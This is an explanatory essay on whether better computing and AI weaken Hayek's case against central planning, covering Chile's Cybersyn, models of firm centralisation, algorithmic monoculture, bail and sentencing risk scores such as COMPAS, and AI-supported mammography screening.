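Beer wanted factories to run themselves unless something went badly wrong. If output at a cotton mill fell below its normal range, Cyberstride would send a warning only to the mill's interventor, who would have a fixed time to deal with it however he liked. If output did not recover in that time, the warning would go to the committee for the textile sector, then to CORFO's general management, and then to senior officials in the operations room, who might move resources from elsewhere. Beer called the choice of time limits "designing freedom", because a longer limit gave a factory more independence.

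Cybersyn drew criticism in Chile and abroad. The Chilean magazine *Ercilla* ran an article under a headline about Mr Beer's "big brother", and the right-wing *Qué Pasa* told readers that the government was controlling them by computer. In Britain, *New Scientist* accused the system of being too centralised. The American computer expert Herb Grosch doubted that Beer's team could have built it so quickly, and called the concept "beastly".

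The critics exaggerated what Cybersyn could do, but they were right to worry about its design. The mill was free only within limits set by state engineers, and the state could tighten them. Its figures went to Santiago whether or not anything was wrong. In practice, the mill did not always get its period of grace. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office ran the numbers every afternoon and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the interventors. Beer had wanted workers to help model their factories, since they knew them best, but many engineers dealt with management instead, and most workers never heard of the system. Beer warned that if a government took his tools without the rest of his plan, they could become "instruments of oppression". In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems.

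Cybersyn hardly rose above the first level on the ladder of authority from information to final decision. Its software flagged figures, and people decided what to do. So the argument was more about which people should receive the warnings, and how soon, than about deference to a machine.

### The truckers' strike

Cybersyn was most useful in October 1972, when truck owners opposed to Allende began a national strike. Flores set up an emergency centre in which about 20 telex machines handled some 2,000 messages a day. Officials learned which roads were open, where fuel was short and which trucks they could still use. A CORFO official credited the network with coordinating 200 trucks with loyal drivers to counter the effects of 40,000 drivers striking. The government survived, though it had to bring three military officers into the cabinet. Afterwards the network supplied a daily production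 report based on figures a few days old. Officials had previously waited about six months for such figures.

The telex machines contributed more to this result than planning by computer did. People who could see a blocked road typed a message about it, and other people read it and sent a truck another way. Hayek could say that this was dispersed knowledge travelling between people. A planner could answer that the messages went to a centre, which then directed the trucks, and that waiting for the price of flour to rise would have been a poor way to feed Santiago that month. Both seem right. A centre can do well when it has one urgent goal and only a few hundred trucks to direct, and during the strike nearly everyone in the room agreed that the priority was to keep food and fuel moving.

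The strike convinced Flores that technology could do little about Chile's larger problems, which included inflation, hoarding, falling copper prices and a lack of foreign credit. Beer drew the opposite lesson and extended his plans to distribution and consumption. Neither man could test his view for long, because the armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. Cybersyn is weak evidence for or against Hayek's argument, because it was never completed and it operated in a country under economic pressure from the United States and close to a coup.

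### Moving decisions to headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens Hayek's argument because it turns local know-how into data that a company can copy and lets headquarters process far more of that data. Their model describes firms, not governments. In one example, a café chain has a headquarters and two branch managers. All three put in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as a manager's work in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They divide the proceeds afterwards, and each share depends partly on what its recipient could earn without the others. A manager who owns her ovens can carry on alone, so she has more reason to make the effort.

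Two numbers determine who should own the branches. The first, λ, measures how much more a manager's effort yields when headquarters runs both branches together, where 1 means no gain. The second, α, is the share of her usual yield that she could get without headquarters, from 0 to 1. The rule for dividing the proceeds gives a weight of 1/6 to the case where she works with headquarters alone and 1/2 to the case where she works by herself. If headquarters owns everything, these cases contribute λ/6 to her incentive. If she owns her branch, they contribute 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

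λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the branches, so central ownership is better overall whenever this condition holds, and sometimes when it does not. If a manager could earn a fifth of her usual yield on her own, the condition holds only if running the branches together raises the yield by more than 60 percent.

The model then adds Hayek's point. Suppose an oven is useless without its manager's knowledge, and nobody can take that knowledge from her. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning the oven if she leaves, and its ownership removes her reason to learn, so the managers should own the branches. If AI can record what she knows, headquarters can own both the oven and the knowledge, and the condition above applies again.

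Processing capacity matters in a similar way. If headquarters can keep track of only K branches out of N, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 branches, a capacity of 20 and an α of 0.2, coordination has to multiply the yield by about 6 to meet the condition. If AI raises the capacity to 100, multiplying it by about 1.2 is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. In their clearest example, which predates modern AI, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a program at headquarters in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central staff decided what each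 store stocked. The four largest American retailers now have over 40 percent of sales, up from less than 15 percent in the 1970s, and firms that invest heavily in information technology have tended to grow larger. In a 2025 experiment with modern AI, however, Anthropic let a language model run a small shop, and it lost money after making some very bad decisions.

The trend fits the model, but most of the evidence concerns tills, satellites and databases. Mergers and cheap imports could also have made retailers larger. Even Walmart is a planned economy only internally. It buys at prices that other firms help to set, and shoppers who dislike its plan can go elsewhere.

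### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several conditions that favour local decisions. People still do better at some tasks that depend on touch or on reading a face, and with rare cases that leave few records. Distance can also require a machine to decide locally. A message takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover has to steer itself. No contract can cover everything that may happen, so a machine on the spot may need the authority to deal with surprises. Laws may require a human to decide, and people may simply want a human judge or coach. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical reasons for local decisions to weaken as AI improves, though legal requirements and the preference for a human do not depend on what AI can do.

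In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their work, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could also spread power out. He points out that a lot of unspoken knowledge is held at headquarters. A café chain's head office knows about marketing and supply, while much of what the branches do is already in the franchise manual. If AI can copy a manager's knowledge, it can copy head office's too, and a café owner could forecast demand without joining a chain. AI also lets one person do work that used to take a department, and it has spread quickly, reaching 40 percent of American adults under 65 by late 2024. Goldfarb doubts that a model of the firm supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He also warns that wider access to AI includes people who want to carry out cyberattacks or build weapons.

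Goldfarb's argument is stronger for skills than for data. A café owner can get marketing advice from a chatbot, but not yesterday's sales figures from 500 rival branches. His example of small sellers on Amazon's marketplace supports both sides, because the sellers choose their own products and prices but all depend on one company's ranking, which is close to Lanier's bottleneck.

### When everyone relies on the same system

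A well-informed centre still makes mistakes, and it makes them everywhere at once. Suppose three independent judges are each right 80 percent of the time and decide by majority. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2 percent of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4 percent, so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. Three copies of one system that is right 85 percent of the time always agree, so their majority is also right 85 percent of the time. The three weaker judges do better as a group because their errors are independent, so two who are right can outvote one who is wrong.

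This advantage depends on the judges' independence. If they all copied the same colleague in 48 percent of cases, and that colleague was also right 80 percent of the time, the majority's accuracy would fall to about 85 percent and the advantage would be gone. Real people share errors. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, note that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents.

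Using several AI models may not help as much as it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

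Firms can also end up worse off when each sensibly decides to use the same algorithm, creating a monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that hire one person each, in random order, from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own reviewers or a more accurate program that gives both firms the same ranking. As an illustration, in a standard model of noisy rankings, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A firm's reviewers rank the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the program does so 60 percent of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

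| | Rival uses its own reviewers | Rival uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewers | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the program | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by using the program whatever its rival does. When both use it, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 each would get if both kept their reviewers. If the program wrongly puts the best candidate last, both firms miss her, whereas a second set of reviewers might have spotted her. The best candidate ends up with neither job 12.7 percent of the time when both firms use the program and 11.6 percent when neither does.

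The loss in this example is tiny. Hedden and Raghavan, one of whom helped to prove the original result, now think monoculture is less of a problem than its critics say. They point out that firms can look for information the shared program lacks, and cite a proof that in one such setting the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models. These findings are less reassuring for a planned economy, where a factory manager may not be allowed to abandon the shared program, as a firm can when it sees an advantage.

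A common worry is that one program will shut the same people out of every job. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen applicants independently at random. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs, so a shared program changes who is left out but not how many. They are right about the total, but this doesn't help someone whom the same mistake excludes every time. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that most research has looked at hiring programs from the employer's side, although an applicant's prospects depend on the decisions of many employers. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that shared biases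 in language models also lead to unequal rates of exclusion.

The best reply in defence of a single centre is that it could pool many opinions. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. A shared program that averaged all the firms' estimates chose slightly better people than the firms did separately, and both did clearly better than a shared program with only one estimate. But producing those separate estimates costs money, and a centre that has just saved money by replacing them may not want to pay for them. Hedden and Raghavan are more worried that a single system will keep choosing options already known to be good and never try the alternatives. In a market, an investor can back a product that everyone else thinks is foolish.

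### Whether better computing answers Hayek

Better computing overcomes the objection to planning that concerned calculation. It also overcomes some of Hayek's objection about knowledge, since supermarket tills now record in seconds the sort of local detail that he thought could never enter into statistics. The remaining objections are mostly that people may not know what they want before they choose and may not tell a planner the truth.

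Hayek's logical problem begins with a "given system of preferences". The economist James Buchanan later denied that such a system exists to be collected, because people work out what they want while choosing among real alternatives. Someone shopping for a coat may find that coats have become expensive, buy a jacket instead and spend the difference on a bicycle she had not planned to buy. Records of such choices exist because people chose freely at prices they had to pay. A planner could reply that AI can predict new choices from millions of these records, but if the planner assigned the coats, the records would soon show only what had been assigned.

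This objection defeats a planner who hands out goods, but it is weaker against Oskar Lange's proposal, which let people choose what to buy and planned only production and investment. But Lange's planner still has to decide which new products to offer. If the planner builds television sets and then finds that people want them, it has partly created that demand and cannot use it as proof that it chose well. Private companies also create demand for their products, but a rival can offer people something else.

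People may also have reasons to mislead a planner. Suppose a planner shares out steel according to need, and a factory needs 100 tonnes. If the manager expects the planner to cut every request by a fifth, she will ask for 125, and the planner will learn to cut further. Soviet managers often hid what their factories could produce, because a good year led to a higher target the next year. Chile had the beginnings of the same problem. An interventor at the appliance maker MADEMSA said employees used the production figures as a basis for bonuses, which gave everyone there a reason to care how the figures looked. Buyers in a market can also lie, but a manager who orders 25 tonnes of steel she does not need has to pay for it.

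Economists have designed rules that give people a reason to be honest. In a sealed auction for steel where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, a buyer who knows what the steel is worth to her can do no better than bid that amount. Sensors also help, since a planner with a meter on the furnace can read its temperature without asking anyone. But the auction is itself a small market, because the winner pays for the steel. It also works less well if the planner uses this year's bids to set next year's prices, because a buyer who bids honestly then faces higher prices.

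A meter also cannot record something that nobody has tried yet. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a café manager learns her neighbourhood's tastes partly because she expects to profit from that knowledge, and they accept that central control may weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills. A chain can copy what its managers learned last year, but unless machines can also do the next round of learning, it still has to give somebody a reason to do it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that control over the economy may bring political power.

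## Bail and sentencing: statistical scores against judges

Predicting whether a defendant will return to court is a much smaller task than planning an economy, and a court can check the prediction within months. Formulas have a long record on tasks like this. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared forecasts by clinicians, who study a person's file, perhaps meet the person, and form an impression, with forecasts made by a clerk who puts some of the facts into a formula. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both methods, on questions such as who would succeed in training or violate parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better.

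Later reviews reached the same conclusion. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl) examined 136 studies and found that the formula was hardly ever less accurate than the clinician. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in only a few. In many of the rest, the two were about equally accurate, but the formula is still preferable in practice because a clinician's time is expensive and a formula costs almost nothing to run.

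### Why simple formulas do well

The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that a formula can predict better than people even if its weights are not carefully chosen. In one of his examples, an admissions committee at the University of Oregon had rated applicants for graduate study. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with professors' ratings of the same students a few years later, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An equally weighted sum of a test score, undergraduate grades and the quality of the applicant's college had a correlation of 0.48. The comparison is a little unfair to the committee, because nobody knows how the applicants it rejected would have done.

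The exact weights in a formula matter little when the facts it uses are positively correlated. Suppose two facts about a defendant, measured on the same scale, have a correlation of 0.5. If one formula counts them equally and another counts the first fact double, their scores have a correlation of 0.98, so they rank people in almost the same order. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing which facts matter but bad at combining them.

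People are also inconsistent. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgements of the same case "noise", the title of their 2021 book. They describe a study from 1981 in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the defendants in the same 16 invented cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by nearly four years on average. The cost of noise follows from a standard equation:

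average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. If a judge's risk estimates are 3 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. A formula with the same bias and no noise has a mean squared error of 9, so it could share all of the judge's prejudices and still be more accurate. Averaging several judges' estimates would also reduce noise, but a defendant normally gets only one judge.

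Judges may already be using something like a formula. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, cites an experiment on bail in which a two-factor rule best described the decisions of about three quarters of the participants. Another study found that judges who said they weighed many factors relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

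Meehl recognised that people should sometimes override a formula. An accurate formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who learns that he broke his leg that morning should ignore the prediction. Human discretion is valuable to the extent that people notice such exceptions, but it does harm if they keep seeing exceptions where there are none.

### The New York bail study

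After an arrest, an American judge often has only a few minutes to decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an algorithm could do better, using the records of about 758,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The algorithm built a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It used the defendant's age, criminal record and current charge, but not race. New York law required bail judges to consider flight risk, so "crime" in the main results mostly means missing a court date.

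Researchers can check a program's choices against what defendants went on to do only if the defendants were released. A defendant who is in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a burglary, so nobody can tell whether jailing him was a mistake. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and a judge releases 80, of whom 8 fail to return. If she jailed the other 20 because they told her they were leaving the state, their failure rate might have been much higher than 10 percent had she released them.

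Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem because New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The program selects for jail the 10 of the lenient judge's 90 with the highest predicted risk. Since all 90 were released, the researchers know how the remaining 80 behaved and can compare them with the strict judge's 80. The strict judge could have seen things in court that the program could not. If that helped her decide, her 80 should have behaved better than the program's.

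This method does not cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. The researchers had to estimate what would have happened if those defendants had been released, and they repeated the simulation under different assumptions about how much judges had seen that the data did not include. In one simulation, the program reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same share of defendants. In another, it reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime.

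Much of the gain came from how judges treated the riskiest defendants. They released nearly half of those in the top 1 percent of predicted risk, and more than half of these then missed court. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, not only the riskiest. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions also did better than the judges, presumably because it copied their general policy without the inconsistency of their individual decisions.

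These are large gains, but they come from a simulation in which the program's decisions are final. The economist Ashesh Rambachan analysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges want. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Automating the decisions where judges make such mistakes improved outcomes, but whether it would help to automate all of their decisions depended on how one weighs jailing people against the misconduct it prevents. His findings support automating some decisions, but they make a weaker case for automation than the simulated gains suggest.

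### What judges want besides a good prediction

Kleinberg and colleagues discuss target mismatch, in which a judge seems to predict badly but may only be pursuing a goal that the program leaves out. She might care more about violent crime than missed court dates, or be unwilling to jail Black defendants at a higher rate. They found that violent crime also fell under the program's choices, as did every other category of crime, and that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. The results also held when they examined whether judges were protecting defendants who had jobs or families. So mismatch does not seem to explain the gains in New York, where the judge's legal task was deliberately narrow.

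Sentencing differs from bail because a sentence may be meant to punish, deter others or show mercy, and a risk score doesn't directly help with any of these. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a risk score, but many judges think a nineteen-year-old deserves less punishment than a forty-year-old for the same crime. Virginia introduced a sentencing score in 2003, and the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that whether judges there followed the score's recommendations depended on the defendant's age, job, marriage and race. Most of these characteristics were associated with lighter sentences, but Black defendants received longer ones. Judges were apparently using the same discretion to be merciful and to discriminate. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggested that always following the score would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, but slightly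 increased reoffending.

Courts want to know whether a person will commit another crime, but studies usually count new arrests or convictions instead. Many crimes never reach the police, and the number that do depends partly on where officers patrol. If officers stop people more often in one neighbourhood, its residents will look riskier than people who behave the same way elsewhere. Missed court dates are measured more reliably because the court itself records them.

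Some critics also object to basing the decision on risk at all. In January 2020 a new law in New York let most people arrested for nonviolent offences go home without bail, whatever their predicted risk. New York City had just acquired its own new algorithm, built by the University of Chicago Crime Lab and discussed in Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021). Julia Dressel, who has studied the accuracy of risk scores, welcomed the law. She told Yale Scientific that nobody should lose their liberty before a fair trial because of a prediction. Making scores more accurate does not answer this objection. A defender of scores can reply that judges will still make predictions in the cases the law leaves to them, and may as well make them accurately. Legislators have since kept changing which cases those are. In November 2025 Texas voters approved a constitutional amendment that requires judges to deny bail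 to people accused of certain serious felonies if prosecutors can prove that release would be unsafe or that the defendant would flee.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its maker, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), has published little about how it works, but outside researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a simple weighted sum. The secrecy therefore seems to be a business decision rather than a consequence of the technology.

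In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation that compared the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent had a score of medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of the white defendants who did not reoffend. Of the white defendants who did reoffend, 48 percent had a low score, compared with 28 percent of the Black defendants who did.

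Northpointe replied that the scores meant about the same thing for both groups. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct, but the two kinds of equality they wanted are generally incompatible.

To see why, take any score that sorts people into high and low risk, and define four quantities for each group:

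- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend whom the score labelled low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the score labelled high risk.

As a share of the whole group, the people correctly labelled high risk are p × (1 − FNR). For each of them, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people with the same label who do not reoffend. Multiplying these gives the share of the group wrongly labelled high risk. Dividing by 1 − p, the share that does not reoffend, gives

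FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this equation in 2017. It implies that if two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows two invented groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
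| Correctly labelled high risk | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 583 | 350 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 233 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

A person in the first group who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labelled high risk as such a person in the second, although the label is equally reliable in both groups. In Broward County, about 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. A label can be equally reliable and have equal error rates in both groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

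A court could insist on equal false positive rates instead. Lowering the first group's rate to 20 percent without missing more reoffenders would require a PPV of about 0.78. "High risk" would then mean a 78 percent chance of reoffending in the first group and 60 percent in the other, and a judge who knew this would have to read the label differently depending on the defendant's race.

The arithmetic applies equally to a judge who sorts people into jail and release, so it is not an argument for going back to judges. With a score, though, a county can measure the error rates before using it and decide which inequality it would rather accept. Most validation studies have not helped with this choice. A review of 11 studies of pretrial scores, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that the scores generally predicted about equally well for different racial groups, though three studies found worse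 predictions for defendants of colour. The review measured fairness roughly as Northpointe did, and its result might have been different by ProPublica's standard.

COMPAS was also not especially accurate. In 2018 Dressel and the computer scientist Hany Farid reported that people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as the program did after reading a short description of each defendant. The participants learned after each guess whether they had been right, which no judge does, and people did considerably worse in later experiments without this feedback. The scores used for bail are not very accurate either. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen person who misbehaves has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, so guessing would give 0.5. Six pretrial scores, including COMPAS, had values between 0.64 and 0.73.

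### *State v. Loomis*

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in a car they linked to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing an officer. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the secret formula for mistakes, that the score described people like him rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

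The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in July 2016. It said that Loomis could check his own answers and the public records the program used, even if he could not see how the program weighed them, and that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. It also accepted that the program used sex to improve accuracy. This argument has some merit, because women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex tends to exaggerate women's risk of reoffending.

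But the court also limited how judges may use a score. They may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the score is based on group data, and that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minorities. In the terms of the bank example, the court allowed COMPAS only as information. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

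The warnings are probably the weakest part of the ruling, which mostly depends on judges being able to tell when a score is wrong. A judge who reads that a score may be unfair to minorities does not learn how unfair it is, or whether to raise or lower it.

### What happens when judges override the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured this ability in a large city on the American east coast. Bail judges there see a recommendation to release or detain, along with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. Judges may overrule the recommendation, and often do. By law they may consider only these two risks, which reduces target mismatch.

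A judge can depart from a recommendation because she thinks the score is wrong about a defendant or because she wants to release more people in general. To isolate the first reason, the researchers held the number of releases constant. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or commit a new offence. If releasing the 80 people with the lowest scores would have led to only 12 such failures, her departures from the score's ranking caused two more. If she had followed the ranking and only been more lenient, there would have been no difference in failures. As in New York, cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved from similar defendants whom other judges released.

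Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent could have done better by flipping a coin. These judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, jailing more low-risk people with no detectable benefit.

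The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode the score about as often, for similar-looking defendants. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which was the one notable difference in background. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, none of which the score included, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. So some judges do notice relevant facts that the score leaves out, which is good evidence against a rule that nobody may ever override it. It is much weaker evidence for letting every judge do so, because most judges in the study could not reliably tell when the score was wrong.

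A court could give this power only to the judges who use it well. But identifying them would take many cases, and defendants might reasonably object if their right to a second opinion depended on which judge they were assigned. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching other judges to look at the factors that the best ones use. That seems easier to defend, though nobody yet knows whether it would work, and the study included only 62 judges.

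Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In Kentucky, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. One explanation is that judges are less likely to be blamed for a released defendant's crime if they followed a program's advice. Elections can instead push judges toward detention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. The judges' behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

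### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The best way to test whether a score helps judges is to show it to them in a random subset of cases. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to estimate the risks that a defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested again for violence. Separate local rules turned the scores into a recommendation. At a first hearing, a commissioner acting as judge either released the defendant on a signature or required cash bail. The commissioner saw the PSA in half of the hearings.

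*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. When commissioners did not see the recommendations, they agreed with them about 70 percent of the time. Seeing the recommendations raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly improve the accuracy of their decisions.

Random assignment helped with the problem of missing outcomes because both halves of the trial should contain about the same share of people who would be arrested again if released on a signature. If fewer people in one half were released and then arrested, the commissioners there must have identified more of the risky ones. The researchers could therefore measure how much the PSA changed the number of mistakes without knowing the total. The trial did not include a system in which the PSA decides alone, so they could only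 calculate the best and worst results such a system might have had.

Even with this uncertainty, following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the commissioners' decisions did. The commissioners were the better choice for anyone who considers unnecessary bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried. For violent crime, the ratio in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), an earlier version of the paper, was only 0.35, so the commissioners were preferable even for someone who considers a new violent offence more than twice as bad as unnecessary bail. The researchers also tried Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on the information used in the PSA. Its recommendations were also too harsh, although this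 is weak evidence about the much stronger models available now.

The two studies compared different things, which may explain the apparent conflict between these results and those of Angelova and colleagues. In the hearings without the PSA, it would have recommended cash bail in 36.5 percent of cases, while commissioners demanded it in 25.2 percent. Much of the PSA's harshness may therefore come from the cut-off that local officials set, which they could change without changing the score. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by comparing each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. The city they studied had also developed its score from local data, and that score predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more sophisticated program like the one in the New York study.

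The PSA seems to have predicted poorly in Dane County. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the trial, found that people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Commissioners took some account of the PSA. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for a new arrest, 45 percent were released on a signature when the commissioner saw the score and 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Yet 28 percent of defendants in one half of the trial and 27 percent in the other were arrested again, and the two halves did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

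Griffin and colleagues give a second possible reason, which would apply even to a perfect score. They estimate that the choice between a signature bond and cash bail would change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of the people arrested. Whether the others returned to court would not depend on the type of bail. The PSA was built to predict who would misbehave, but a commissioner choosing between the two types needs to know whose behaviour cash bail would change. This is another kind of target mismatch, and it would be less of a problem where the alternative to release is jail, because detention restricts the behaviour of everyone detained.

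Before these findings appeared, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that Dane County commissioners would receive the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020. They remain free to ignore it. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, advised officials there to limit their use of the scores for missed court dates, clarify when staff may override the PSA, and track what happens when they do.

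Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research up to 2025 and concluded that risk scores have had at most modest effects on court decisions. They found no sign that judges follow the scores blindly, and in Virginia the effect of the recommendations shrank over time. The accuracy that Meehl and Kleinberg documented is of little use if judges ignore the score in the wrong cases. But in Dane County, forcing judges to follow the score would have made decisions worse.

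## Medical diagnosis when the machine is more accurate than the doctor

Doctors, like judges who use risk scores, must decide when to overrule a program that is sometimes more accurate than they are. The evidence is better in medicine than in the courts because hospitals can run large randomised trials, and a later test often shows whether the doctor or the program was right.

### The Swedish mammography trial

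Sweden regularly invites women between 40 and 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and two radiologists normally read each one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial comparing this double reading with AI-supported reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods.

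The program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for more tests, using the program's output only as advice. But the score determined how many radiologists read each examination, which reduced their reading workload by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

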